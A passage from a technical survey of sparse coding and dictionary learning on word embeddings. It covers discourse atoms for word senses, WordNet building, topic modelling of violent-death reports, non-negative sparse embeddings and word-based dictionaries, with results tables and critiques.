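To choose the number of atoms, they ran k-SVD several times from different random starting points and compared the dictionaries. A large share of the atoms in one run had a very close counterpart in another. Combining two dictionaries and merging the duplicates gave a dictionary about the same size as each one alone. It would have been larger if each run had found a different part of a much larger set of atoms.

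This is good evidence that the atoms reflect something in the data, though Arora and colleagues give no figure for the overlap. It's weaker evidence that 2,000 is the right number. Peng and colleagues argue that a small dictionary recovers the most common features, and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this with sparse autoencoders on two large text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 elements had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,000 elements. If word embeddings behave the same way, runs with 2,000 atoms could agree even though there are more atoms to find. But Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017), in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, report that the atoms of word vectors become repetitive beyond a few thousand, so the right number may not be much higher than 2,000.

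About 100 of the atoms either appeared in the codes of a great many words or had no words close to them. They seemed to have no meaning, so Arora and colleagues discarded them.

Arora and colleagues tried linking the limit of five atoms to a word's frequency, since common words tend to have more senses, but this didn't help. Raising the limit for all words mostly adds noise, because the atoms in a word's code tend to be nearly at right angles. The squares of their weights therefore add up to at most about the squared length of the word vector. If that length is one, five equal weights can be at most 0.45 each, and twenty at most 0.22. Among 2,000 random directions in 300 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.2 with it, so a weight of that size could come from a rare sense or from chance.

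Nearly all the weights came out positive, in line with the theory, although k-SVD allows negative ones.

### The atoms for "tie" and "spring"

Arora and colleagues published the five atoms for each of two ambiguous words. The table shows some of the words nearest to each atom.

| | "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt | beginning, until, months, earlier |
| 2 | season, teams, winning, league | dampers, brakes, suspension, absorbers |
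| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching | flower, flowers, flowering, fragrant |
| 4 | wires, cables, wiring, electrical | creek, brook, river, fork |
| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto | humid, winters, summers, warm |

The first atom for "tie" is clearly the garment. The second and third both concern sport, and the third is close to the sense of a drawn match. The fourth might relate to fastening, but its words are about electrical wiring. The fifth is about opera singers and is wrong; Arora and colleagues note that the last atom or two are often mistakes.

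The results for "spring" are better. Its second atom corresponds to the metal coil, grouped with other car parts, and its fourth to a source of water. The other three of its five atoms relate to the season, through the calendar, flowers and the weather. None corresponds to the verb meaning "to leap". The act of fastening is also missing from the atoms for "tie", unless the one about wires counts. Arora and colleagues say the method works better for nouns than for other parts of speech.

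In these examples, flowers and humid summers are different topics, so they get different atoms, even though "spring" has the same sense in both. Conversely, a single atom may cover several senses that occur in similar contexts.

The atoms often represent very clear topics. One has "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol" among its nearest words, another has "thoroughbred", "preakness" and "fillies", and a third consists of hand movements such as "slapping", "pulling" and "plucking". Arora and colleagues also applied sparse coding to the atoms themselves, representing each with at most two of 200 second-level atoms. This grouped jazz, rock, classical and country under music, and represented biochemistry as approximately a sum of biology and chemistry.

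The atoms can also help find example sentences for a dictionary. For "ring", Arora and colleagues took the atoms of the word and its inflected forms and searched for the sentences that matched them best. The top seven included sentences about an emerald ring, a ringing phone, a wrestler's ring name and a commutative ring in algebra, a sense missing from WordNet.

### Tests of the recovered senses

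Three tests measure how well the atoms capture senses in general. The first is the word sense induction task from SemEval 2010, a public competition. A program sorts sentences containing an ambiguous word into groups, and the organisers use two scores to compare these groups with senses labelled by hand. V-measure is higher when each group contains only one sense and each sense stays in one group, and it tends to rise with the number of groups. The paired F-score compares the pairs of sentences placed in the same group with the pairs that share a labelled sense, and it tends to be higher when there are a few large groups.

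With two groups per word, the results table gives the atoms a lower V-measure and a higher F-score than the subspace method of Mu and colleagues, though the accompanying text reverses the comparison. Neither method is clearly better. Putting every sentence into one group gives a V-measure of zero but can still give a high F-score if one sense dominates, so the atoms' higher F-score may only mean that their groups were less even in size.

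The second test uses pairs of words, each shown in a sentence, and human ratings of how similar the two words are in those contexts. Arora and colleagues used the context to estimate a vector for each word's relevant sense. The correlation with human ratings was 0.652, compared with 0.622 for plain skip-gram vectors, which ignore the sentence. The improvement is modest, and word vectors seem to capture much of what people rate without separating senses.

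Arora and colleagues designed the third test, which they called a police lineup. It adapts the word intrusion test, in which people look for the odd word in a list. They chose 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses in WordNet, and college students described each sense with eight related words. For example, the tool sense of "axe" became "handle, harvest, cutting, split, tool, wood, battle, chop". The program receives a word and 20 such descriptions, and has to pick out the ones that describe the word's true senses. The rest describe random senses of other words.

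When the program picked four descriptions per word, 65% of its picks were correct (precision), and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). Picking four at random would give about 18% and 20%. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well as the program, while native speakers scored between 75% and 90%. Atoms from other embeddings also worked. In the 2016 version of the paper, the program scored 63% precision and 70% recall with its original embeddings. Scores with GloVe were less than one percentage point lower, and word2vec reduced precision by about two points and recall by about five.

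The lineup is a fairly easy test, though. The wrong answers are random senses of unrelated words, so recognising the general topic is usually enough. The program never has to tell two senses of the same word apart, because both are correct answers.

It's also unclear how much of the success comes from the atoms. The program scores each description by how well its eight words match an atom plus how well they match the ambiguous word's own vector. If that vector is a sum of senses, it should already match descriptions of the common senses better than it matches random descriptions. The obvious comparison is with a program that uses only the word's vector, but the 2016 version compares the method with random guessing and with three graph-clustering programs that did little better than chance. Those programs were built to group web search results, and they often returned coherent groups unrelated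 to the word's senses, such as "dog, dogs, breed" for "abstract".

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the atoms are too coarse for fine distinctions between senses. They suggest having a person look through the 20 atoms closest to a word instead of accepting the top five. The 20 usually include the senses missing from the top five. The person can also accept a different number of atoms for each word, such as two for one and nine for another.

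### Building WordNets

Khodak and colleagues used the atoms to help build WordNets for French and Russian. Their method translates a word into English and collects every WordNet sense of the translations as a candidate. The French word "foie", for example, translates as "liver", which has four senses in WordNet: the organ, the meat, a person who lives in a certain way, and a person who lives in a certain place. Only the first two apply to "foie". The method represents each candidate by a vector built from translated synonyms, related words, definitions and example sentences, and accepts the candidates whose vectors are close enough to that of the French word.

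The program uses the atoms in its last step, to recover correct senses that narrowly miss the threshold. Each language has 2,000 atoms, and each word uses at most four. For each pair of a word and an atom, the program looks for a group of five words that are close to the word, to the atom and to each other. This makes the coarse atoms more specific, and the procedure could separate Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox. If a rejected sense shares an atom with an accepted one and their word groups are similar, the program tests the rejected sense again with a lower threshold.

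Khodak and colleagues tested the results on 600 words per language, using a score that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. A simple average of translated synonyms scored 60.6 for French and 54.5 for Russian. Most of the improvement came from the richer sense vectors, which raised the scores to 66.2 and 64.5. Adding the atoms raised them slightly further, to 68.4 and 65.2.

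Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *xSense*, object that someone still has to guess an atom's meaning from its neighbours. Their system replaces k-SVD with a sparse autoencoder, uses the sentence a word appears in to choose the relevant elements of the word's code, and writes a definition of the word as used there. For words in the training data, its best version scored 40.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the reference definition, compared with 33.8 for the best earlier system. For new words, the scores were 12.4 and 12.0, so the elements did little to help the system define them.

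### Discourse atoms as topics

The atoms have been used more in social science, where researchers want topics rather than word senses. *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths* (Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues, 2022) introduced discourse atom topic modelling and applied it to a US database of more than 300,000 violent deaths between 2003 and 2017. The database contains public health workers' summaries of police and coroners' reports. Researchers had mostly used its standard fields, such as age and manner of death, because there was too much text to read.

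They trained 200-dimensional word2vec vectors on these summaries and ran k-SVD with between 15 and 2,000 atoms. According to the 2021 preprint of the study, they chose the number of atoms by measuring how similar each atom's 25 nearest words were to one another, how many of these words were unique to one atom, and how much of the variation in the word vectors the atoms explained. Above about 225 atoms, the lists of nearest words began to overlap heavily and extra atoms explained little more. With 225 atoms, 94% of the words on the lists were distinct, and the atoms explained 63% of the variation.

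That is about a ninth as many atoms as Arora and colleagues used for Wikipedia, and barely more than the number of dimensions. The corpus is narrower, and the two groups also used different criteria. Arora and colleagues looked at how many atoms different runs agreed on, while Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues wanted a list of distinct topics that a person could work through.

To find the topics in a summary, the method moves a window along the text and averages the word vectors inside it, giving less weight to frequent words. It then subtracts a direction common to all the windows and assigns the window to the nearest atom. It does not use the words' own sparse codes, which were central to recovering word senses.

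Some of the topics describe circumstances that the standard fields don't record. One has "unkempt", "messy" and "cluttered" among its nearest words, and another has "prepaid_funeral", "burial" and "deeds" (the program joins common phrases into single terms). A third includes "everything_seemed_fine", "ran_errands" and "ate_breakfast". The researchers chose the labels after reading the 25 nearest terms, so the interpretation depends on their judgement.

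Because atoms and words share a space, the researchers could also compare the atoms with a gender direction, the average vector of words like "she" and "woman" minus that of words like "he" and "man". The most feminine topic along this direction was sedatives and pain medication, and the most masculine was the military. A topic's position along the direction correlated at 0.69 with how much more often it appeared in summaries about women than in those about men. This correlation is a useful check because the victim's sex comes from a separate field in the database.

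A follow-up, *Aggression, Escalation, and Other Latent Themes in Legal Intervention Deaths* (Arseniev-Koehler, Foster and colleagues, 2022), used eight topics related to dangerousness to compare how the summaries describe Black and white men killed by law enforcement. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used dictionary learning on word vectors to find topics in newspaper articles and social media posts about AI. In 57 interviews, they asked AI professionals what the topics meant to them and how the topics related to one another.

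## Sparse, overcomplete and non-negative word vectors

Arora and colleagues limited every word to five atoms but allowed weights of either sign. Most other work on word vectors used the L1 penalty instead of a fixed limit to keep codes sparse, and often ruled out negative weights. Unlike Arora and colleagues, these researchers wanted the codes to replace the original vectors, giving each word a list of mostly zeros in which every position means something.

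### Non-negative sparse embedding

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE) in 2012, before word2vec. Its input X is a table of corpus statistics with one column per word, so it doesn't need finished word vectors. The statistics are typically based on positive PMI (PMI with negative values replaced by zero). NNSE factors X into a dictionary D and codes A using the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalty, but requires the entries of A to be non-negative and each dictionary element to have length at most one.

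Part of the case for these constraints comes from psychology. When people list the properties of a chair, they may mention its legs and seat, but not that it has no fur and cannot fly. The lists are also short, typically about 20 to 30 features per word in research cited by Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016) in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*. A code with a few positive weights has the same form as these lists.

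The dimensions of a sparse word vector can represent groups of similar nouns rather than properties such as having legs. *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning* (Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues, 2014) gives an example for "chair", where the top words of the three strongest dimensions are "chairs, seating, couches", "mattress, futon, mattresses" and "supervisor, coordinator, advisor". These groups cover two senses of the word.

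Fyshe and colleagues also tested whether brain recordings could improve the codes. They had recordings from 18 people who looked at 60 concrete nouns, each shown with a line drawing. Nine people were in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen, and nine in an MEG scanner, which measures magnetic fields from neurons. Joint NNSE adds a second reconstruction error for these 60 words:

‖X − DA‖² + ‖Y − D′A′‖² + λ · (sum of the weights in A)

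Here Y contains one person's recordings, A′ is the part of A for the 60 words, and D′ links each dimension to a pattern of brain activity. The same codes must therefore fit both the text and the recordings. The other nouns, about 17,000, have only text data, but the recordings can still affect their codes through the shared dictionary D.

To check the result, Fyshe and colleagues collected answers to 218 questions about each noun, such as "Is it alive?" and "Can it bend?". Distances between the joint codes matched distances between the answers better than text-only distances did. In a second test, a program had to match two words with another person's brain recordings of them, where guessing would be right half the time. The joint codes based on fMRI did about 6% better on average than the best text-only codes, and those based on MEG worked just as well on fMRI recordings, so the improvement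 doesn't depend on one person's brain or one type of scanner.

The advantage remained, at about 7%, when they trained with recordings for only 30 of the words and tested on the other 30. Some of this advantage may come from the brain's response to the drawings rather than to the words' meanings, although the method includes 11 extra features, such as word length, to account for such effects.

The brain dictionary D′ also helps check what the dimensions mean. In one person's model, the dimension whose top words were "ankle", "elbow" and "knee" corresponded to activity in areas already known to respond to words for body parts. Another, with "buffet", "brunch" and "lunch", corresponded to a region that researchers associate with taste.

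### Sparse coding of finished vectors

Faruqui and colleagues apply sparse coding to already trained vectors, so their method works with any embedding. Subgradient descent is the obvious way to fit the codes. It adjusts each weight in small steps that lower the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, but the steps almost never land exactly on zero. In the earlier example with x = (3, 4), d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the best code for λ = 1 was 4.5d₃. Suppose d₃ already has this weight, but d₁ has a weight of 0.03. The penalty pushes the weight of d₁ down with a force of 1, while the reconstruction error pushes it up with about 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to about −0.02. Now both forces push it up, and the next step takes it to about 0.15. The weight keeps jumping around zero, and smaller steps only make the jumps smaller.

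Faruqui and colleagues therefore use regularised dual averaging. For each weight, this algorithm keeps a running average ḡ of the gradient of the reconstruction error alone, without the penalty. It then sets

weight = 0, if |ḡ| ≤ λ

weight = −sign(ḡ) · s · (|ḡ| − λ), otherwise

where the scale s depends on the number of steps so far and the size of past gradients. The average gradient estimates how much the error would fall if the weight moved away from zero, and λ is the cost of moving it. If the benefit doesn't exceed the cost, the weight becomes exactly zero. At the best code in the example, the gradients for d₁ and d₂ are −0.6 and −0.8. Both are smaller than 1 in absolute value, so neither element gets a weight.

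For non-negative codes, the algorithm also replaces any negative result with zero. The paper's printed objective requires the dictionary to be non-negative as well, but its text applies the constraint only to the codes. The text is probably right, because the product of two non-negative matrices can't reproduce the negative coordinates of ordinary word vectors. A non-negative dictionary would also make the result depend on the arbitrary axes of the embedding.

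The last step makes the codes binary. Traditional language-processing systems often describe words by yes-or-no features, and Faruqui and colleagues wanted vectors of the same kind. Finding the best binary code directly is NP-hard, and a vocabulary of 100,000 words with 1,000 elements would involve about 100 million unknowns. They instead replace every nonzero weight in the non-negative codes with 1, which discards the size of each weight.

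### Settings and results

Faruqui and colleagues applied the method to four published sets of word vectors: GloVe; skip-gram; "global context" vectors, from a network that also takes the whole document into account; and "multilingual" vectors, which combine text in several languages. For each set they tried three values of λ and dictionaries with 10 or 20 times as many elements as the vectors have dimensions. Among the settings that made at least 90% of the weights zero, they kept those that did best on a separate word-similarity test.

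The last three columns give average scores on seven other tasks, out of 100. The numbers of nonzero weights follow from the dictionary sizes and percentages of zeros.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Zeros | Nonzero weights per word | Original | Sparse | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 → 3,000 | 91% | about 270 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Skip-gram | 300 → 3,000 | 92% | about 240 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
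| Global context | 50 → 500 | 98% | about 10 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 48 → 960 | 93% | about 67 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

On average, the sparse codes beat the original vectors by 4.2 points and the binary codes by 4.8. (The average given for the original GloVe vectors seems to be a mistake, since the seven scores average 75.9.) The binary codes' result is surprising, given how much information they discard.

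The GloVe codes are 91% zeros, but an average word still has about 270 nonzero weights, almost as many as the 300 numbers in its original vector and roughly ten times the number of properties people list for a word. Some words may have much denser codes than the average. Faruqui and colleagues report that words for animals in the global context set share 102 active dimensions, although the average word in that set has about ten nonzero weights.

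The individual dimensions look more coherent after sparse coding. Among the five global context dimensions with the highest variance, one originally had the top words "combat, guard, honor, bow, trim, naval" and another had "see, n't, recommended, depending, part". After sparse coding, the top five included "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief" and "relationships, connections, identity, relations", but also the more mixed "stadium, belt, championship, toll, ride, coach". People were also better at spotting an odd word among a dimension's top words when the vectors were sparse.

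### Sparsity or more dimensions?

The codes come entirely from the original vectors, so they contain no new information about the words. Why do they score higher?

Six of the seven tasks use logistic regression, a linear classifier. They include judging whether a film review is positive, deciding what type of answer a question calls for, and telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey. In most of them, the classifier receives the average of a text's word vectors and learns a weight for each dimension. This is equivalent to scoring every word and averaging the scores. With 300 dimensions, the classifier has only 300 weights to set the scores of the whole vocabulary, so it can't change the score of "terrible" without also changing those of many other words. It can adjust the scores more independently with 3,000 dimensions.

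The seventh task, SimLex, has no classifier. It measures how well the cosines between word vectors agree with human similarity ratings of 999 word pairs. Sparse coding improves SimLex by only about 0.5 points on average, compared with about 4.9 on the other six tasks, as expected if the benefit comes mainly from giving a classifier more dimensions. The score falls from 43.6 to 41.7 with skip-gram vectors and from 28.7 to 28.1 with the multilingual vectors.

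Faruqui and colleagues varied the dictionary size by expanding the GloVe vectors by factors from 1 to 20. Average performance rose steadily up to a factor of 10, then began to fall. They also tried two simple ways of making the vectors sparse without adding dimensions. Replacing positive coordinates with 1 and the rest with 0 lowered the average score across the four sets of vectors from 71.0 to 69.0. Keeping only the signs of large coordinates lowered it to 69.8. Both methods are crude and operate on the arbitrary original axes, so they are not a fair test of sparsity in general.

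Sun and colleagues provide a better comparison. They trained CBOW, the variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, on a billion words of Wikipedia. They then applied the sparse coding method to the resulting vectors with two dictionary sizes. Their four tests, three of word similarity and one of analogies, use no classifier.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Zeros | Analogies | Average of four tests |
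|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense CBOW | 300 | 0% | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| Sparse coding of the same vectors | 300 | 88% | 28.7 | 39.4 |
| Sparse coding of the same vectors | 3,000 | 96% | 67.4 | 54.6 |
| CBOW trained with an L1 penalty | 300 | 90% | 70.1 | 56.3 |

Sparse codes perform much worse than the original dense vectors when both have the same number of dimensions. With ten times as many dimensions, the codes perform almost as well. The remaining loss is mostly in analogies, while similarity scores barely change.

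Dense vectors also benefit from more dimensions when a linear classifier uses them. Yogatama, Faruqui and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, trained six kinds of dense vectors with 52 and with 520 dimensions. The larger vectors scored about 7 to 9 points higher on the film-review task. This evidence is only suggestive, because larger vectors trained from scratch can also store more information about the corpus.

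So most of the gain probably comes from the extra dimensions. But sparsity still plays a part, because extra dimensions help a linear classifier only if they are not linear combinations of the old ones. In sparse coding, the L1 penalty provides this nonlinearity by switching elements on for some words and off for others. A dense nonlinear expansion to 3,000 dimensions might work just as well, but Faruqui and colleagues did not test one, so their results can't show whether the gain depends on sparsity. For interpretability, it may be enough that sparse coding with a large dictionary reduces performance so little.

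### Building sparsity into training

The method in the last row of the second table instead imposes sparsity while training the embedding. Sun and colleagues add an L1 penalty on the word vectors to the CBOW objective. Ordinary training is even less likely to produce zeros here, because each update uses only a small piece of text and the resulting noise keeps pushing coordinates away from zero. They therefore also use regularised dual averaging.

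Their vectors have about 30 nonzero coordinates out of 300, close to the number of properties people list, and on average perform as well as the dense vectors. They score lower on analogies but higher on SimLex (44.5 versus 38.8). One dimension's top words are "poisson, parametric, markov, bayesian, stochastic", and another's are "hugely, enormously, immensely, wildly, tremendously". Training with the penalty seems to preserve much more than compressing finished vectors to the same number of dimensions, presumably because the model can adapt to it while learning.

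The penalty also means that rotating the axes now changes the objective. The vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, but their absolute coordinates add up to 5 and 7, so the first has a smaller penalty. The penalty doesn't apply to the context vectors, so training could remove most of it by shrinking the word vectors and lengthening the context vectors to compensate, but the high share of zeros suggests that this wasn't a serious problem.

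A non-negativity constraint also limits rotation, because most rotations would make some coordinates negative. *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2015) adds this constraint to skip-gram by setting to zero any coordinate that an update makes negative. If an update would zero too many coordinates at once (more than about five with 300 dimensions), the algorithm first reduces the step size.

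On three word-similarity tests, the vectors from Luo and colleagues scored 4 to 7 points higher than ordinary skip-gram vectors trained on the same text. Choosing the step size carefully made a large difference to how coherent people found the dimensions. But Luo and colleagues use no L1 penalty and don't report how many coordinates are zero, so it's unclear how sparse the vectors are.

Yogatama and colleagues return to a table of PMI values, as in NNSE, but replace the L1 penalty with one that arranges the dimensions in trees. Each tree has a root, four branches and eight leaves, and a dimension can be nonzero only if all the dimensions above it are. To achieve this, the penalty adds up, for every dimension i,

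‖(weight of i, weights of all dimensions below i)‖

This is the length of the group, not its squared length, so it can push a whole group to zero at once. The dimensions near the root are meant to capture general contexts, and the leaves more specific ones. In the codes for "animal", "horse" and "elephant", the weights that differ in sign are indeed mostly at the leaves.

With 520 dimensions, the tree penalty did better than the plain L1 penalty on every task, scoring 41.3% compared with 15.5% on semantic analogies. But it left 85% of the weights nonzero (91% with 52 dimensions), and the plain L1 codes were sparser, so the benefit seems to come from the hierarchy rather than from sparsity.

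### One dictionary for many languages

Dictionaries learned separately for English and Hungarian would not be comparable, because nothing makes the tenth element in one correspond to the tenth in the other. Even within one language, L1-based dictionary learning tends to give different results from run to run, as *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation* (2023) points out.

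*Massively Multilingual Sparse Word Representations* (Berend, 2020) avoids this by learning a single dictionary of 1,200 elements from 100-dimensional English vectors and reusing it for the other languages. For each language, the method takes a list of words with their English translations and finds the rotation that brings the words' vectors as close as possible to those of their translations. It then rotates the vectors of the whole vocabulary and computes their non-negative codes using the English dictionary. A word and its translation should therefore use similar elements.

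With the dictionary fixed, finding the codes is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also global. Processing 27 languages took 4 hours, compared with 300 hours for a method that learns a new dictionary for each language and ties its codes to the English ones.

Berend measured how well the dimensions align with broad categories of meaning that people had assigned to words. For English, the score was 0.819, compared with 0.808 for the slower method and 0.635 for the best dense vectors. The measure is based on correlated combinations of dimensions, so having 1,200 dimensions probably helps here too.

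With the shared codes, a classifier trained in one language can also be used in another. Berend trained classifiers on English sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, then tested them in 15 languages. Their average accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 49.3% for classifiers that used averaged activations from a multilingual version of BERT. Guessing would give 33%. In English, the sparse codes did better than BERT, at 61.5% to 58.3%.

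In these codes, rare words tend to have more nonzero weights than common ones. Berend suggests that rare words have more specialised meanings, which take more elements to describe. But their vectors are also noisier because they come from fewer examples, and fitting noise takes extra elements.

A follow-up, *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD*, applies dictionary learning to contextual activations to tell word senses apart. The sparse codes and a new way of mapping between monolingual models together raised the average F-score over 17 languages from 62.0 to 68.5.

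## Naming the dictionary elements: word factors and dictionaries made of words

A sparse code is readable only if someone knows what its elements stand for. Zhang and colleagues learn the dictionary, then name its elements by looking at the words that use them. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, instead builds the dictionary from the vectors of ordinary words, so almost every element already has a word as its label.

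### Learning word factors

Zhang and colleagues, who include Bruno Olshausen from the original work on images, learned 1,000 word factors, working mainly with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Words may involve different numbers of factors to different degrees, so the researchers did not fix the number of factors per word, as k-SVD does, or make the weights binary. They found the weights with FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, minimising half the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty with λ = 0.5 and allowing no negative weights. Each step moves all the weights in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error. It then subtracts the same small amount from every weight and replaces negative results with zero, so unneeded weights end up at exactly zero.

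In the earlier example, x = (3, 4), d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If all weights start at zero, the inner products of x with the three elements are 3, 4 and 5. With a step size of 0.5, the weights move to 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and subtracting 0.25 for the penalty leaves 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25. Over the following steps, the weight on d₃ slowly grows and the other two shrink, because d₃ can replace d₁ and d₂ at a lower total weight. After nearly 50 steps, the weights on d₁ and d₂ are exactly zero, and the weight on d₃ settles at 4.5. FISTA gets there faster by adding momentum, so each step starts from a point slightly further along the direction the weights have been moving. Zhang and colleagues report that 500 steps were enough for their vectors.

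The program draws words in batches of 100, in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, so common words shape the dictionary much more than rare ones. After coding each batch, it adjusts the factors once to improve the reconstruction. Training on 200,000 batches took two to three hours on one graphics card. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) later applied non-negative sparse coding to BERT's activations.

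### Names from top words

To name a factor, Zhang and colleagues multiply its weight in each word by the word's frequency. They then list the top words that together make up 20% of the total, usually no more than 200, and look for what these words have in common. One factor's list has about 70 words, such as "strongest", "funniest" and "largest", so they called the factor "superlative". Another factor's list has about 120, starting with "nationalism", "liberalism" and "socialism", so they called that factor "ideology".

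Fewer than 10% of the factors had no meaning that the researchers could identify from their own reading of the word lists. Some of these factors had low weights in more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others grouped rare or common words regardless of meaning, possibly because of the sampling by frequency. The names also don't account for the words that make up the other 80% of a factor's use, so a name could fit the strongest words but be wrong for most of the rest.

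Several factors often have similar meanings, such as a whole group for the past tense. Zhang and colleagues grouped such factors by how strongly they appear together in the codes of the same words, again giving more weight to frequent words. They kept only the strongest links of each factor to form a network. Spectral clustering then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing this network to give each factor coordinates. Strongly linked factors get similar coordinates, and k-means clustering sorts them into groups.

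### Decomposing "apple"

The vector for "apple" has four main factors:

v(apple) ≈ a₁ · technology + a₂ · fruit + a₃ · dessert + a₄ · organism + smaller terms

The first factor reflects the company, and the other three describe the fruit as a fruit, an ingredient and a living thing. The number of factors therefore differs from the number of senses, as it did with the atoms for "spring". Other words have factors for grammar as well as meaning. For example, "won" has factors for matches, awards, sports and the past tense.

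Some decompositions reveal quirks of the training data or the embedding method. "King" has a "bedding" factor in the Common Crawl vectors, presumably from king-size beds, but not in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, "king" co-occurs more than 30 times as often with the top words of the "royal" factor as with those of the "bedding" factor. In fastText, an embedding method that also uses the letter sequences within words, "sing" has an unusually high weight on a "present tense" factor because the word contains "ing".

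### Factor arithmetic and analogies

Zhang and colleagues also added factors to word vectors or subtracted them, then looked up the word nearest to the result. They multiplied the factors by 4 because the factors have length one, while the word vectors have an average length of 7.2.

| Calculation | Nearest word |
|---|---|
| king + 4 × female | queen |
| hospital + 4 × vehicle | ambulance |
| good + 4 × superlative | best |
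| Italy + 4 × national | Italian |
| unwise + 4 × negative prefix | prudent |
| soldier − 4 × military | man |
| dancers − 4 × profession | dance |
| kindle − 4 × book | ipad |

The eight examples are striking, but they were chosen, and no success rate is given. The results also probably exclude the starting word. If a factor is at right angles to a word vector of average length, adding 4 times the factor leaves a cosine of 0.87 with the original vector, so "king" would probably still be closer than "queen". The "unwise" example doesn't quite fit the factor's name, since "unwise" already has a negative prefix.

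The analogy test gives a more systematic measure. The usual method answers "bad is to worse as cheap is to what?" by finding the word nearest to "worse" − "bad" + "cheap". This gives "cheapest" instead of the correct "cheaper". Zhang and colleagues added a condition based on the factor groups. For example, when the answer should be "queen", a candidate word must have a higher weight on the "female" group than the male words in that part of the test.

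| Vectors | Usual method | With factor groups |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 72.7% | 76.6% |
| CBOW | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| fastText | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| GloVe | 72.7% | 78.0% |

The test has 14 categories, which makes 56 comparisons across the four embeddings. Accuracy rose in 50 of them and fell in three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to clustering that failed to group the right factors.

However, the comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its condition uses the other words in the category to determine which difference matters, while the usual method uses only the three words in the question. The gains therefore show that the factors track these differences well, but not that they would help with an isolated analogy. Accuracy also rose on three new categories, from 59.6% to 67.2% with GloVe, but Zhang and colleagues had used the factors to find those categories.

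### A dictionary made of words

Templeton, who later worked on sparse autoencoders for large language models, avoids naming altogether. Of the dictionary's 3,000 elements, 2,989 come from words and 11 from grammar. Templeton starts with fastText vectors for the 30,000 most frequent words. Keeping only lowercase nouns, verbs and adjectives from a standard English vocabulary leaves about 11,000 candidates. An algorithm then picks words one at a time, giving priority to those close to many other words but different from those already picked.

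Templeton's longer thesis, *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding* (2020), compares this with choosing candidates at random. The random dictionary reconstructed the vectors just as well and scored within two percentage points of the original on analogies and film reviews. The choice of words therefore matters little for performance, although Templeton didn't repeat the human tests with the random dictionary.

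The grammatical directions solve a problem from the early experiments, where the code for "swimming" consisted of "swimmer", "swimmers", "pool", "diving" and "rowing". Each of these words contributes some meaning and some grammar, and a reader can't tell which part is needed to represent "swimming". Templeton built a noun direction by averaging the vectors of all nouns, and did the same for five other parts of speech and for capitalised words. Three more directions, for plurals, participles and the past tense, are each the average difference between the two words in about 50 pairs. The last direction is the main direction of variation in the whole vocabulary, which is associated with words like "the" that occur in every context.

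Templeton made these 11 directions perpendicular to one another, subtracted them from the word elements, and scaled the results back to length one. The element labelled "nitrogen" is therefore the word's vector with the grammatical directions removed. The subtraction shortened half the elements by less than 20%, and none by more than half.

To code a word, the program first takes the inner product of its vector with each grammatical direction and subtracts these components. It then runs FISTA on the remainder with an L1 penalty, this time allowing negative weights. With a penalty of 0.35, a word has about 20 nonzero weights on average, and more than half of these are grammatical. Leaving out the grammatical terms, the equation for "carbon" is

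carbon ≈ 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + 0.09 aluminum + 0.07 greenhouse + 0.05 forestry + 0.02 sink

This describes the contexts in which "carbon" appears rather than what carbon is. "Global" probably comes from global warming and "sink" from carbon sinks. The grammatical weights are −0.21 for noun and +0.16 for adjective, perhaps because of phrases like "carbon dioxide".

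The equations are also rough. At this setting, the average cosine between a word's vector and its reconstruction is only 0.67, so the equation accounts for less than half of the vector's squared length. A penalty of 0.1 raises the cosine to 0.91 but gives each word about 127 nonzero weights, too many to read comfortably.

### Results on tasks and with people

Templeton compared these codes with the original vectors and with a dictionary of 3,000 elements learned by the method of Faruqui and colleagues. "Reconstructed" vectors are the 300-dimensional vectors that the codes represent.

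| Vectors | Nonzero weights | Analogies | Film reviews | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fastText | 300 | 88% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Learned dictionary | 136 | 65% | 85.5% | 84.4% |
| Word dictionary, penalty 0.1 | 127 | 50% | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| Reconstructed, penalty 0.1 | 300 | 83% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Word dictionary, penalty 0.35 | 20 | 20% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| Reconstructed, penalty 0.35 | 300 | 33% | 83.0% | 75.8% |

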